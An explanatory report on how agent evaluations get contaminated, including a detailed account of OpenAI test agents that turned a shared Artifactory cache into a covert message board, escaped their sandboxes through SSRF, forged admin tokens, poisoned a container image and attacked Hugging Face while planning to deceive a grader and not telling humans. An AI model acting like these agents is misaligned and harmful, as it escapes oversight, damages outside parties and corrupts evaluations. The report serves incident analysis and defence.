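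Agents can also leave traces on public websites. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a finding from Anthropic's 2026 account of testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the open web. Some commercial websites automatically turned agents' search queries into lasting public pages, so a search alone left a trace, as a request does in a cache that fills on demand. Later agents could find these pages, which could contain an earlier agent's guess about the answer or its way of breaking up the question.

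The LessWrong post reports this finding second-hand and does not show that these pages raised any agent's score. The pages may hold only earlier agents' guesses. Complete records of earlier attempts are more useful to a later agent. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) audited agents that search the web and found five forms of answer leakage, including access to previous agents' solution traces. It counted a leak only if an automated search flagged the agent's activity and a language model judged that the retrieved content closely matched the test question.

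### Measured effects on scores

The best measurements of how leaks affect scores come from cases where the answers were already in the environment when a run began. SWE-Bench-Pro tests agents on repairing real software. Its public containers include each project's later history, so an agent can look up the developers' own repair. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing this history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45 to 50.58 per cent, GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66 points. Other models' scores were flat or changed no more than chance would explain.

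Opus had opened the developers' fix directly in 4.67 per cent of tasks. Models that rarely look at a project's history gain little from the leak. But when the researchers told agents to inspect the history, two Qwen models scored 17 and 21 per cent higher with the leak than in the cleaned containers.

*PBT-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents write a certain kind of software test, had a leak with no detectable effect. Its setup sometimes left backup copies of files it had modified, and agents read them in 383 of 4,800 workspaces. Within 160 groups that each included runs where agents read the backups and runs where they didn't, recall did not differ significantly (p = 0.31). This does not rule out a small effect, and the researchers reran 672 workspaces anyway. The result still shows that how often agents open a leaked file is a poor measure of how much their scores rose.

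Automated searches can also overstate the number of leaks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) used a deliberately sensitive scanner to search the files and logs of seven tasks for signs of leaked answers. The scanner produced 348 hits, but human reviewers found no real leaks among them. Some hits, for example, came from agents using the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had invented.

### An illustration with 100 runs

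None of these studies measured how a leak builds up as more runs use the same store, so the numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose each run has a 2 per cent chance of solving a task on its own, and an evaluator carries out 100 runs one after another. If the runs share nothing, the expected pass rate is 2 per cent.

Now suppose that the first run to succeed leaves its answer in a shared store, and every later run copies it. Run number t fails only if it and all the runs before it would have failed on their own, which has probability 0.98^t. Its chance of passing is therefore 1 − 0.98^t. This is 2 per cent for the first run, 18 per cent for the tenth, 64 per cent for the fiftieth and 87 per cent for the hundredth. The expected pass rate is the average over all 100 runs:

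(1/100) × Σ (1 − 0.98^t), for t from 1 to 100, ≈ 57.5 per cent.

The agent is no better at the task than before. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the likelihood of at least one correct solution in k attempts. In the illustration, run t's chance of passing equals pass@t, so an evaluator who reports 57.5 per cent as the success rate for a single attempt is reporting the average of pass@1 through pass@100.

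Evaluators repeat tasks because agents' results vary, but repetition helps much less when runs can copy each other. In the illustration, there is a 13 per cent chance that no run solves the task, which gives a measured pass rate of zero, and a 20 per cent chance that one of the first 11 runs solves it, which gives a pass rate of at least 90 per cent. The measured pass rate depends mostly on when the first success happens.

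Even occasional copying can inflate the pass rate. If a run that cannot solve the task copies an available answer with probability c, the expected pass rate is about 2 + 55.5c per cent. If one in ten such runs copies (c = 0.1), the expected pass rate is about 7.5 per cent, almost four times the true rate of 2 per cent.

Running agents ten at a time reduces the effect only slightly. Even if runs in the same group cannot copy from each other, the expected rate with full copying is still about 53.5 per cent. Launching all 100 together would prevent copying only if no run finished early enough for another to use its answer. On DeepSeek's platform, half of the sampled containers lasted no more than 17.4 minutes, but the longest-lived 1 per cent lasted over three hours, so a quick run could leave an answer for a slow one that started at the same time.

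In training, the same leak would affect what the model learns. About 55.5 of the 57.5 passes expected in the illustration would come from copying, so software that rewards every pass equally would mostly reward the model for finding answers in the shared store.

### A taxonomy of contamination

Evaluators use "contamination" to mean test answers reaching a model by a route the test's designers did not intend. They were first concerned about test questions in the model's training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) identified a similar problem in agents that search online during a test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, August 2026) combined both problems in a taxonomy of five types, ordered by the remedy that each one defeats.

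Four types concern what the model learned in training: the test questions themselves, the documents they came from, later events that revealed the answers, or many questions with the same pattern. Keeping the test private prevents only the first of these. The remaining type, acquired contamination, covers answers that an agent obtains during the evaluation, and it has three levels:

- **5a, environmental:** the answer is already in the evaluation environment, for example in a project's history or a leftover file.
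- **5b, retrieval:** the agent finds the answer on the open web.
- **5c, adversarial:** the agent gets through the boundary that was supposed to isolate it.

Angulo and colleagues classify a shared store that remains after a run ends as level 5a. Their example is the package cache that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. They define the level by what the environment holds, whether or not the agent can reach a network.

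Applying these definitions to the observed leaks shows which differences the taxonomy captures.

| Leak | Where the information came from | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Later project history in SWE-Bench-Pro | The environment as its developers built it | 5a |
| Results copied in *ResearchGym* | Earlier runs | 5a |
| Unfinished solution in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* | A run still in progress | 5a |
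| Newer package releases at DeepSeek | The internet, through a permitted service | 5a or 5b |
| Web pages created by agents' searches | Earlier runs, through the internet | 5b, if a guess counts as an answer |

The taxonomy separates leaks through the test environment (5a) from leaks through the open web (5b), but it does not separate leaks within a run from leaks between runs. Angulo and colleagues recognise that a shared store can carry information both within a run and between runs, but both cases fall under 5a. Leaks between runs can also fall under 5b if they pass through a public website. A package service that fetches from the internet makes 5a and 5b harder to tell apart, because an agent with no direct internet access can use it to obtain public files.

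The taxonomy sorts leaks by their remedies, so it should put leaks between runs in a separate class. Developers can remove a project's later history from a container once, and every run that starts from the cleaned container is safe from that leak. Each run can add answers to a shared store, however, so the operator has to separate the store by run or reset it between runs.

Some tests need saved files to persist within a run without reaching other runs. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines what personal agents save and later reuse. Its test lets an agent write files in a first conversation and read them in a follow-up, but nothing may pass to another run or to a parallel worker, where it would contaminate the results.

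Angulo and colleagues treat acquired contamination as a property of a single run and want evaluators to report it with each score. This is better than certifying a benchmark once, because the same benchmark may be secure in one laboratory and leak in another. But in the illustration, the sixtieth run's chance of passing depends on the previous 59 runs. Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form covers network access, environment cleaning, transcript review and boundary monitoring. To judge whether 100 runs were independent, a reader would also need to know which stores the runs shared, the order they ran in and when the operator reset those stores.

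The category is hard to apply even without this distinction. Two people outside the project used the taxonomy to code 29 documents, including benchmark papers and AI companies' reports on their models. They agreed on the code for acquired contamination only 55 per cent of the time. After a clarification, 18 disagreements remained, ten of them about whether the category applied. The full audit included 21 documents on tests where the system could have obtained outside information during the run, and only one fully reported a control to prevent this.

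## How OpenAI's isolated agents communicated through a package repository

From May to July 2026, agents at OpenAI used Artifactory to exchange messages between sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Two reports published on 26 August describe the case in detail. Angulo and colleagues used it as their example of a shared store that outlasts a run.

OpenAI wrote one of the two reports from its own records, which go back to training runs in April and May. METR published the other. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents wrote and did, mainly between 7 and 13 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI supplied their data and drew partly on their findings in its own report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation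 than agreement between two separate investigations would be, and OpenAI is almost the only source for events before July.

### From a stray file to a message board

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | First known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to Artifactory | OpenAI |
| 12 May, 17:06 | First message to other agents | OpenAI |
| 17 June, 00:49 | First confirmed two-way coordination on a second Artifactory server | OpenAI |
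| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes Artifactory unavailable | OpenAI |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server comes online | OpenAI |
| 8 July, 16:01 | First message-board entry on the rebuilt server | OpenAI |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | First message on what became the main board | METR |

OpenAI does not explain the file of 20 April. The next file it describes was created by accident. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

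Four days later, another agent needed the missing protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file and see a note left in Artifactory. On 13 May, other agents probing the server began to find notes like this one and added their own requests and replies.

OpenAI later found the same pattern elsewhere in its training records. Agents wrote notes to a shared system as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Other agents found the notes and sometimes inferred that they were not alone. The agents that wrote the notes may not have been trying to communicate, so a rule against sending messages might not have covered what they did.

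The exchange on 17 June took place on a second Artifactory server, so the behaviour did not depend on one machine. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents there got the idea from the first server.

METR saw one transcript from before the rebuild, from an agent that gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. In it, the agent discovers a board where agents with different tasks were helping each other. The transcript confirms that a board existed in June but does not show when or how the first one began.

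### Why the agents did not need to break in

The agents built the first board with the installation credential that many workloads shared, so Artifactory could not use it to hide one agent's files from another.

Separate credentials might not have been enough to isolate the agents. METR explains that Artifactory did not isolate different users' activity, so agents could see what others had installed before any of them had tried to communicate. One agent noted in its reasoning that the cache contained the paths other users had fetched, and that this was important. Ordinary installations had left a cache fingerprint that the agent could read by looking at the cache's contents, without having to time any downloads.

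The history of the main July board shows how an agent can get from reading such traces to writing messages:

1. The agent was looking for code or other information in Artifactory that might help with its task. It noticed that it could create directories in one area of the cache, and made several as tests.

2. It concluded over the next seven hours that its task was impossible. It had been told to attack a program through one particular flaw, but the program discarded everything the flaw could affect.

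3. By then it had also noticed that many other agents were using the same server.

4. It reasoned that some of them might have the same task or a related one, and that a directory name could carry a request for help. It then posted one.

These steps required no permissions beyond those an agent needs to install packages. When another agent found the board, it described the cache as a "covert mailbox among agents".

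### What the July repair missed

Responders investigating the outage of 4 July found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline and made several changes over the next two days.

| Change | What it dealt with | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A new server with an empty cache | Old messages and altered settings | New messages |
| No shared credential for new workloads | The login that agents had used for the first board | Anything a workload could do without it |
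| Blocks on the vulnerable functions | The known route to administrator rights | Functions that worked as designed |
| Limits on the types of request | Some ways of using the server | Creating and listing directories |

OpenAI allowed its security evaluations to resume on 7 July. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 that day, and according to OpenAI, the first entry on a new board appeared 19 hours later.

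Agents had previously written their notes inside files. On the rebuilt server, they put messages in directory names instead. Kemmerer's matrix has separate rows for file content and the directory listing, and blocking communication through one does not block it through the other. Any agent that could add a directory could still leave a message, and any agent that could browse the cache could read it.

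OpenAI does not say whether the repair had blocked ordinary file uploads. The agents split files into pieces that would fit in names, which suggests that the repair had at least made ordinary uploads difficult. Limits on name length slowed the agents, but METR still counted more than a million of these pieces, which made up about 5,900 files, or roughly 180 pieces per file.

Removing the shared credential may also have left agents with anonymous access rather than their own accounts, in which case the server could distinguish them no better than before. One agent quoted by METR noted that it could browse Artifactory without logging in. The agents had trouble telling each other apart too, because anyone could post under any name. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, 19 agents adopted digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages that day.

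Directory names were one of several remaining channels. An earlier, less popular board on the new server used page names, which the cache recorded when agents requested the pages. Agents also communicated through descriptive fields attached to cached items. Those fields already appear in the June transcript that METR saw, so the repair apparently left an old method open as well as a new one.

The repair was a reasonable response to a break-in, since the standard remedies are to fix the flaw and withdraw the stolen access. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not know about the message board at the time or understand its significance. Fixing software flaws would not have closed the board, because the agents were using functions that worked as intended.

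OpenAI and METR give different start times for the new board. OpenAI's time, 16:01, is about seven hours before METR's time for the first message on the main board. METR says the founding agent had also been able to create directories for seven hours before it posted, so OpenAI may have counted one of the agent's test directories as the first message. METR had to reconstruct many of its times, so it can't settle the question to the minute.

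The board lasted until 20 July, when responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from its research container platform.

### How the July board grew

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, METR estimates, about 1,200 agents had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Its classification by type gives a slightly higher total:

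| Type | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination of work | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Total | 75,449 |

The part of the cache that held the board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of them were messages or pieces of files. The rest did not look like deliberate communication, but METR's impression from an initial inspection is that under 5 per cent of them came from ordinary package use. Most seemed to come from attempts to cheat on security tasks. An administrator who looked at a sample of the cache would probably have seen that something was wrong, even if they could not read the messages.

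The messages made the runs depend on each other. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help others.

After agents found a way to the internet through Artifactory, the board also helped them attack Hugging Face. On the morning of 11 July, an agent posted a working method for reading files from Hugging Face's servers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. METR puts the total at about 700. By that afternoon, roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

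Participants often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. METR searched for agents that considered telling a human and found between three and six, but none of them told one. Some reported it on the message board instead. An operator therefore can't count on one agent to report another, at least with these models and this task.

### How METR arrived at its figures

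METR relied on OpenAI for a copy of the board's area of the cache and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

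The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could find. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. A later check by OpenAI indicated that these contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript that mentioned the main board, and METR then substantially expanded and revised its report.

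To test how complete the larger collection was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI system look for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 messages. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, and for one it found nothing. If those matches are correct, agents missing from the collection probably wrote less than 5 per cent of the messages. Many transcripts were also incomplete, often because a container had reset, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

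This check does not cover communication elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory that week. METR considers this estimate plausible but did not examine it closely.

No person could have read all the material, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, did most of the analysis and wrote more than a thousand pages. The investigators caught some of the agents' errors, such as leaving out a large amount of data for a chart, and expect that others remain. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

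OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report before publication. It did not pay for the work but gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR says that, apart from omissions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it considered whether harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

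These limits make counts that require interpretation, such as who took part in the attack or why, less certain than the finding that agents communicated on a large scale. That finding comes directly from the messages and does not depend on an AI system's judgement.

### Tasks that no model solved

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent passes by obtaining a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so on average an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as any other task.

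A task that was never solved is not necessarily impossible. According to METR, the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be attacked through the flaw the task specifies. That is more than the 22 per cent that were never solved, possibly because an agent can sometimes get the flag another way. OpenAI's scoring did not check which flaw an agent had used.

METR suggests that the nature of the tasks led agents to Artifactory. An agent that cannot find a solution starts to look more widely. Since the tasks concern flaws in existing software, an obvious next step is to look for another version of the software or for published instructions. The package service was one of the few places where an agent without internet access could look, and other agents had left traces there.

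Time may explain part of the connection. OpenAI reports that agents became more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. An agent stops once it solves its task, so one that cannot solve it works longer and has more chances to find the board. The 93 per cent figure does not separate the effect of the extra hours from the effect of having no legitimate solution.

Having an unsolved task was also far from enough to make an agent join the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000 and the tasks were spread evenly, about 4,400 agents had a task that no model had solved. Even if all 1,200 participants were among them, nearly three-quarters of those agents never joined.

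Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could have submitted the results. They held off and kept working because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check. Much of the later work by agents on the board, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about or deceive the grader they expected.

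### What training may have reinforced

OpenAI believes its training helped cause the behaviour. It trains its frontier models with the collaboration tool described earlier, and working with other agents through that tool improves results. OpenAI thinks the models learned from this to collaborate, and then did so through channels it had not provided. In rare cases during training, agents communicated through improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced this.

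The internal research model had a particular opportunity to learn this because OpenAI trained it while the first board existed. If OpenAI is right, emptying the cache on 6 July removed the old messages but not the tendency to write new ones.

The evidence comes from OpenAI's later review of one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The constant overall rate is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the explanation, that rewards steadily make agents communicate more. The rise in serious cases fits better, but it could also have happened because the model became more capable or because later agents found more on the boards to share.

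A second review found that agents in one training run increasingly probed systems outside their task, especially when their normal tools did not work. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website had no function for it. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and the training software rewarded it. The agent did not communicate with anyone, but the example shows that training can reward an agent for going beyond its permitted tools.

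METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. GPT-5.6 Sol also used the July board, so the behaviour was not confined to the internal model. Neither OpenAI nor METR says how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, so the small share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents does not show that this model was less inclined to take part.

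OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This may be true of the attack on Hugging Face. That explanation is less convincing for the message boards, because agents had left notes during ordinary training tasks in May, coordinated on a second server in June, and started two more boards within three days of the first server being replaced.

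### No comparison with separate repositories

Neither OpenAI nor METR compared these agents with others that had the same tasks but separate repositories. The evidence shows that the shared repository carried the messages, but not how often the agents would have cheated, or found another way to communicate, without it.

The transcripts cannot fill this gap because the final search selected agents that had used the main board. METR therefore had few or no records of agents that never found the board, or found it but did not use it. OpenAI's comparisons between tasks and between working times cover more agents, but all of those agents shared a repository.

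In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. This suggests that instructions can make a large difference. But the experiment measured attacks on infrastructure rather than communication, and it did not vary whether the agents shared a repository.

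Separate repositories might not have prevented every exchange. METR found agents also sharing files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, although its scans suggest that these carried only a small part of the communication. The agents needed internet access to use those services, and they had first gained that access through Artifactory too.

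## The same repository as a route out of the sandbox, and the missed alerts

Artifactory connected two networks that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Sandboxes without internet access could send it requests, and it could contact the internet to fetch packages for them. Between May and July 2026, agents used it as a relay to outside websites, took control of the server, and left stolen credentials on it where other agents could find them. Staff noticed parts of this in May, June and early July, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July.

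### An internet relay

The agents got out of the sandbox through server-side request forgery (SSRF), by making Artifactory send requests for them. An attempt on 8 May failed. On 26 May agents succeeded, partly by using information from the message board, and could then reach outside websites through Artifactory. On 12 June they also made Artifactory send a request to its own internal interface, which matters because servers often trust requests from their own machine more than outside requests.

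OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July closed only some of the routes. The rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, hours after OpenAI had resumed its security evaluations, agents reached the public bug tracker of the Chromium browser project. OpenAI attributes the July escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

This kind of repair is hard to complete. Artifactory supports more than 20 package formats, and each has its own rules for finding and fetching files, so fixing the support for one format can leave a flaw in another. Later that month, JFrog fixed three SSRF flaws, each in the support for a different format.

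On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. The network rules had worked as written, but they allowed traffic to Artifactory, which could itself go online, so the isolation depended heavily on that one service.

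The relay could also carry large files in the other direction. On 12 July, an agent used Artifactory to bring a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account into OpenAI's research environment.

### Control of the server

Agents became administrators of Artifactory twice before the alert of 19 July, through different flaws.

On 26 June, agents exploited a weakness in how Artifactory renewed access tokens, the temporary credentials that programs use instead of a password. The login that many workloads shared for installing packages was enough to obtain an administrator's token. Within 25 minutes, the agents had created two administrator accounts. They then installed plugins, scripts that add functions to Artifactory, and from 29 June could use them to run commands on the server. OpenAI ended this access when it took the server offline on 5 July.

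On 13 July, agents gained control of the rebuilt server. They had Artifactory fetch and cache a malicious Ruby package, and a flaw in how it processed such packages let them run code. They used this to steal Artifactory's token-signing key and forge an administrator's token. Half an hour later they were listing the server's users, groups and permissions.

A stolen signing key does more damage than a stolen password because whoever holds it can keep creating valid tokens, even after the operator deletes the intruder's account. The operator has to replace the key to lock the intruder out, but OpenAI did not yet know that anyone had taken it.

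### Keys left for another run

On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation run regained administrator access without having to break in again. Earlier agents had left signing-key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens in parts of the Artifactory cache that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents found these files, decrypted the key, and forged an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

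OpenAI does not say when agents saved this material. The key was probably the one stolen on 13 July, because that is the only earlier theft of such a key for which OpenAI's report gives a date.

Deleting the earlier agents' sandboxes would not have prevented this, because the material was in the cache and the key still worked. Separate accounts for each run would not have been enough either, since the files were open to users with no account.

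The run on 19 July used a different internal model. It belonged to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Its agents did not have to find the flaw that had exposed the key. Treating each run as a measure of one model's abilities would therefore have credited this model with another model's work.

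Beyond packages, the new access gave the agents control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud and credentials for the services that store its secrets and manage its accounts. Agents read 956 secrets that day, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They also created public network connections that may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI says none of this contributed to the Hugging Face breach, which had ended six days earlier.

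### A container image under a trusted name

The agents also tried to change what another workload would receive. Beginning on 9 July, one run tried to poison Artifactory's cache of container images. It aimed at an image from CyberGym, a security benchmark whose containers served as targets in OpenAI's evaluations.

Agents had found leaked credentials for a user's account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI does not name, and published their own image there. They then exploited CVE-2026-66384, a flaw that made Artifactory fetch that image but store it under the trusted image's name. The flaw resembles the name confusion that Stepankin found in 2024.

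In this run, the agent was trying to pass its own test. If OpenAI's system had created or restarted the target container, it could have pulled the agents' image and run it automatically. The agent would then have controlled the program it was supposed to attack, and could have completed the task without breaking into it.

OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the cache succeeded, but found no evidence that another workload pulled or ran the image. Any workload that requested the trusted image through that server could have received the wrong one. No safeguard would have caught the substitution, so damage was avoided because nobody requested the image. Checking the image against a hash recorded outside the cache could have exposed the change.

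Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of only 5.3 out of 10 and credits its discovery to Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI. The score is based on the assumptions that an attack is difficult, requires a login and does not expose confidential data. Difficulty offers less protection when hundreds of agents can work on the problem for days. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has put the flaw on its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

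### The harm at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose some of the company's own credentials, which were on the board within half an hour. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator access to parts of the company's infrastructure, and copied private data and four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also modified a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. In a comment published by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, Rob T. Lee says that the defending team rebuilt a third of its infrastructure instead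 of trying to clean it.

### Which flaws JFrog fixed, and when

JFrog fixed nine flaws on 27 July, according to *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, its official record for customers who run the product themselves. The record lists the same nine for both versions released that day, 7.146.34 and 7.161.15. The security company Rescana names only eight.

Rescana's list does not include CVE-2026-65922. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65922* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that could let a user with limited access write to restricted internal records.

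Of the nine flaws, three allowed SSRF, two let users gain higher privileges, and two let them write data where they should not. One exposed information about builds, and one allowed code execution. JFrog rated five high severity and four medium.

The token-refresh flaw was not among the nine because JFrog had fixed it on 15 July. But OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) dates its public record to 27 July, so a count of records published that day would include it. JFrog's release notes also describe some security fixes without giving them a number in the catalogue.

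The table matches the actions of OpenAI's agents to flaws in JFrog's records. OpenAI identifies only CVE-2026-66384 by number, so the other matches are based on the descriptions.

| What the agents did | Date | Likely flaw | Public fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet through Artifactory | From 26 May, and again from 8 July | One or more of several SSRF flaws | 27 July for three of them |
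| Became administrators through a token | 26 June | CVE-2026-65616 | 15 July |
| Stored their image under a trusted name | From 9 July | CVE-2026-66384 | 12 August |
| Ran code on the server | 13 July | CVE-2026-65617 | 27 July |

The companies' first statements left it unclear how many flaws the models had used. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, while JFrog wrote of several flaws. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* pointed out this difference and noted that neither company had confirmed whether the agents had used the newly published flaws. OpenAI's August report describes several flaws, which fits JFrog's version.

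JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. This is hard to reconcile with the published dates. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and told JFrog about the token flaw the next day, but JFrog did not release the fix until nine days after that. The claim does not fit the dates when counted from the alert of 19 July either, because JFrog released the fix for the code-execution flaw eight days after the alert and the fix for the image flaw more than three weeks after it. JFrog may have given OpenAI fixes before releasing them, or it may be counting OpenAI's blocks on the vulnerable functions as patches. Such blocks can protect a server but leave the flaw in the software, and OpenAI's first set did not keep the agents out.

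JFrog's release notes from 15 July to 28 August list fixes for at least 38 numbered flaws in Artifactory, 21 of them in a single release on 12 August. Some of the flaws could expose private package information to users without permission to read it, which matters for isolation between tenants even if nobody reaches the internet. On 5 September, JFrog disabled remote plugin installation by default. OpenAI's agents had used this feature to run commands in June. JFrog described the change as security hardening and did not mention the agents.

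One of the 38 flaws, CVE-2026-82329, put other JFrog customers at risk. According to The Stack, it lets an attacker with no login gain administrator rights under the default settings, and JFrog fixed it on 28 August. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting it by September and that CISA added it to its list on 2 September. Neither source connects the flaw with OpenAI's agents.

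### How much depended on anonymous access

In its notices for the 15 and 27 July releases, JFrog says that an attacker could combine several flaws into a critical attack if the server allowed anonymous access. JFrog adds that this setting is off by default and that it does not recommend turning it on for production systems. This implies that OpenAI's configuration was partly responsible.

OpenAI's timeline partly supports this. After the rebuild, agents without a login probed the part of Artifactory that issues tokens, and on 9 July the server issued them anonymous tokens valid for a year. The agents later tried to use these tokens to gain administrator rights, but failed. Ten days after that, anonymous readers could still open the files that contained the signing key.

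But turning off anonymous access would not have removed the flaws. The token-refresh attack of 26 June started from a valid login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw that any logged-in user could exploit, and anonymous access let people without a login exploit it too. For a similar flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026) lists read access to one kind of repository as the only requirement. An agent that can install packages usually has at least that level of access.

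Artifactory could give an anonymous user's token to a caller who had not logged in, even when an administrator had disabled anonymous access, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026). That entry does not mention OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI does not say whether it had deliberately enabled anonymous access. Disabling it would still have been sensible, because that would have closed the simplest way to read what another run had left behind.

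### The alerts

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network, traced to ExploitGym | Advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken over Artifactory | Took the server offline and rebuilt it |
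| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory | Investigated and stopped the evaluation |

The May observation came from an internal team, but OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. The observation came six weeks before the agents escaped from the rebuilt server, and it already included agents communicating through Artifactory and agents reaching the internet, the two main elements of the July incident.

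On 27 June, a security monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network will respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a "network pivot", a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI does not explain this advice. The responders may have thought the agents were doing roughly what the test asked, since ExploitGym is a hacking test and scanning a network is a normal step in hacking. If so, they misjudged the test's scope, because the agents were given a program to attack, not the service that supplied their packages. Agents had obtained administrator rights the evening before, but OpenAI does not say that anyone discovered this before July.

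The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which became unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, plugins that could run commands, and altered settings, which showed that somebody had taken over the server. The responders shut it down, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and deployed a replacement server. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

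By then, different people at OpenAI had seen the message board, the use of Artifactory as a pivot, and the takeover of the server. OpenAI does not say how the 27 June finding failed to reach the leaders responsible for detection and response. It is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

Its report suggests two reasons. Agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of a safety or security incident, so recognising it can take specialists from several teams. Security responders look for stolen access and altered systems, and they found both on 5 July. Someone fixing a break-in could easily see a few notes between test agents as a curiosity. A researcher who studies model behaviour might have realised that the agents would try again on a clean server.

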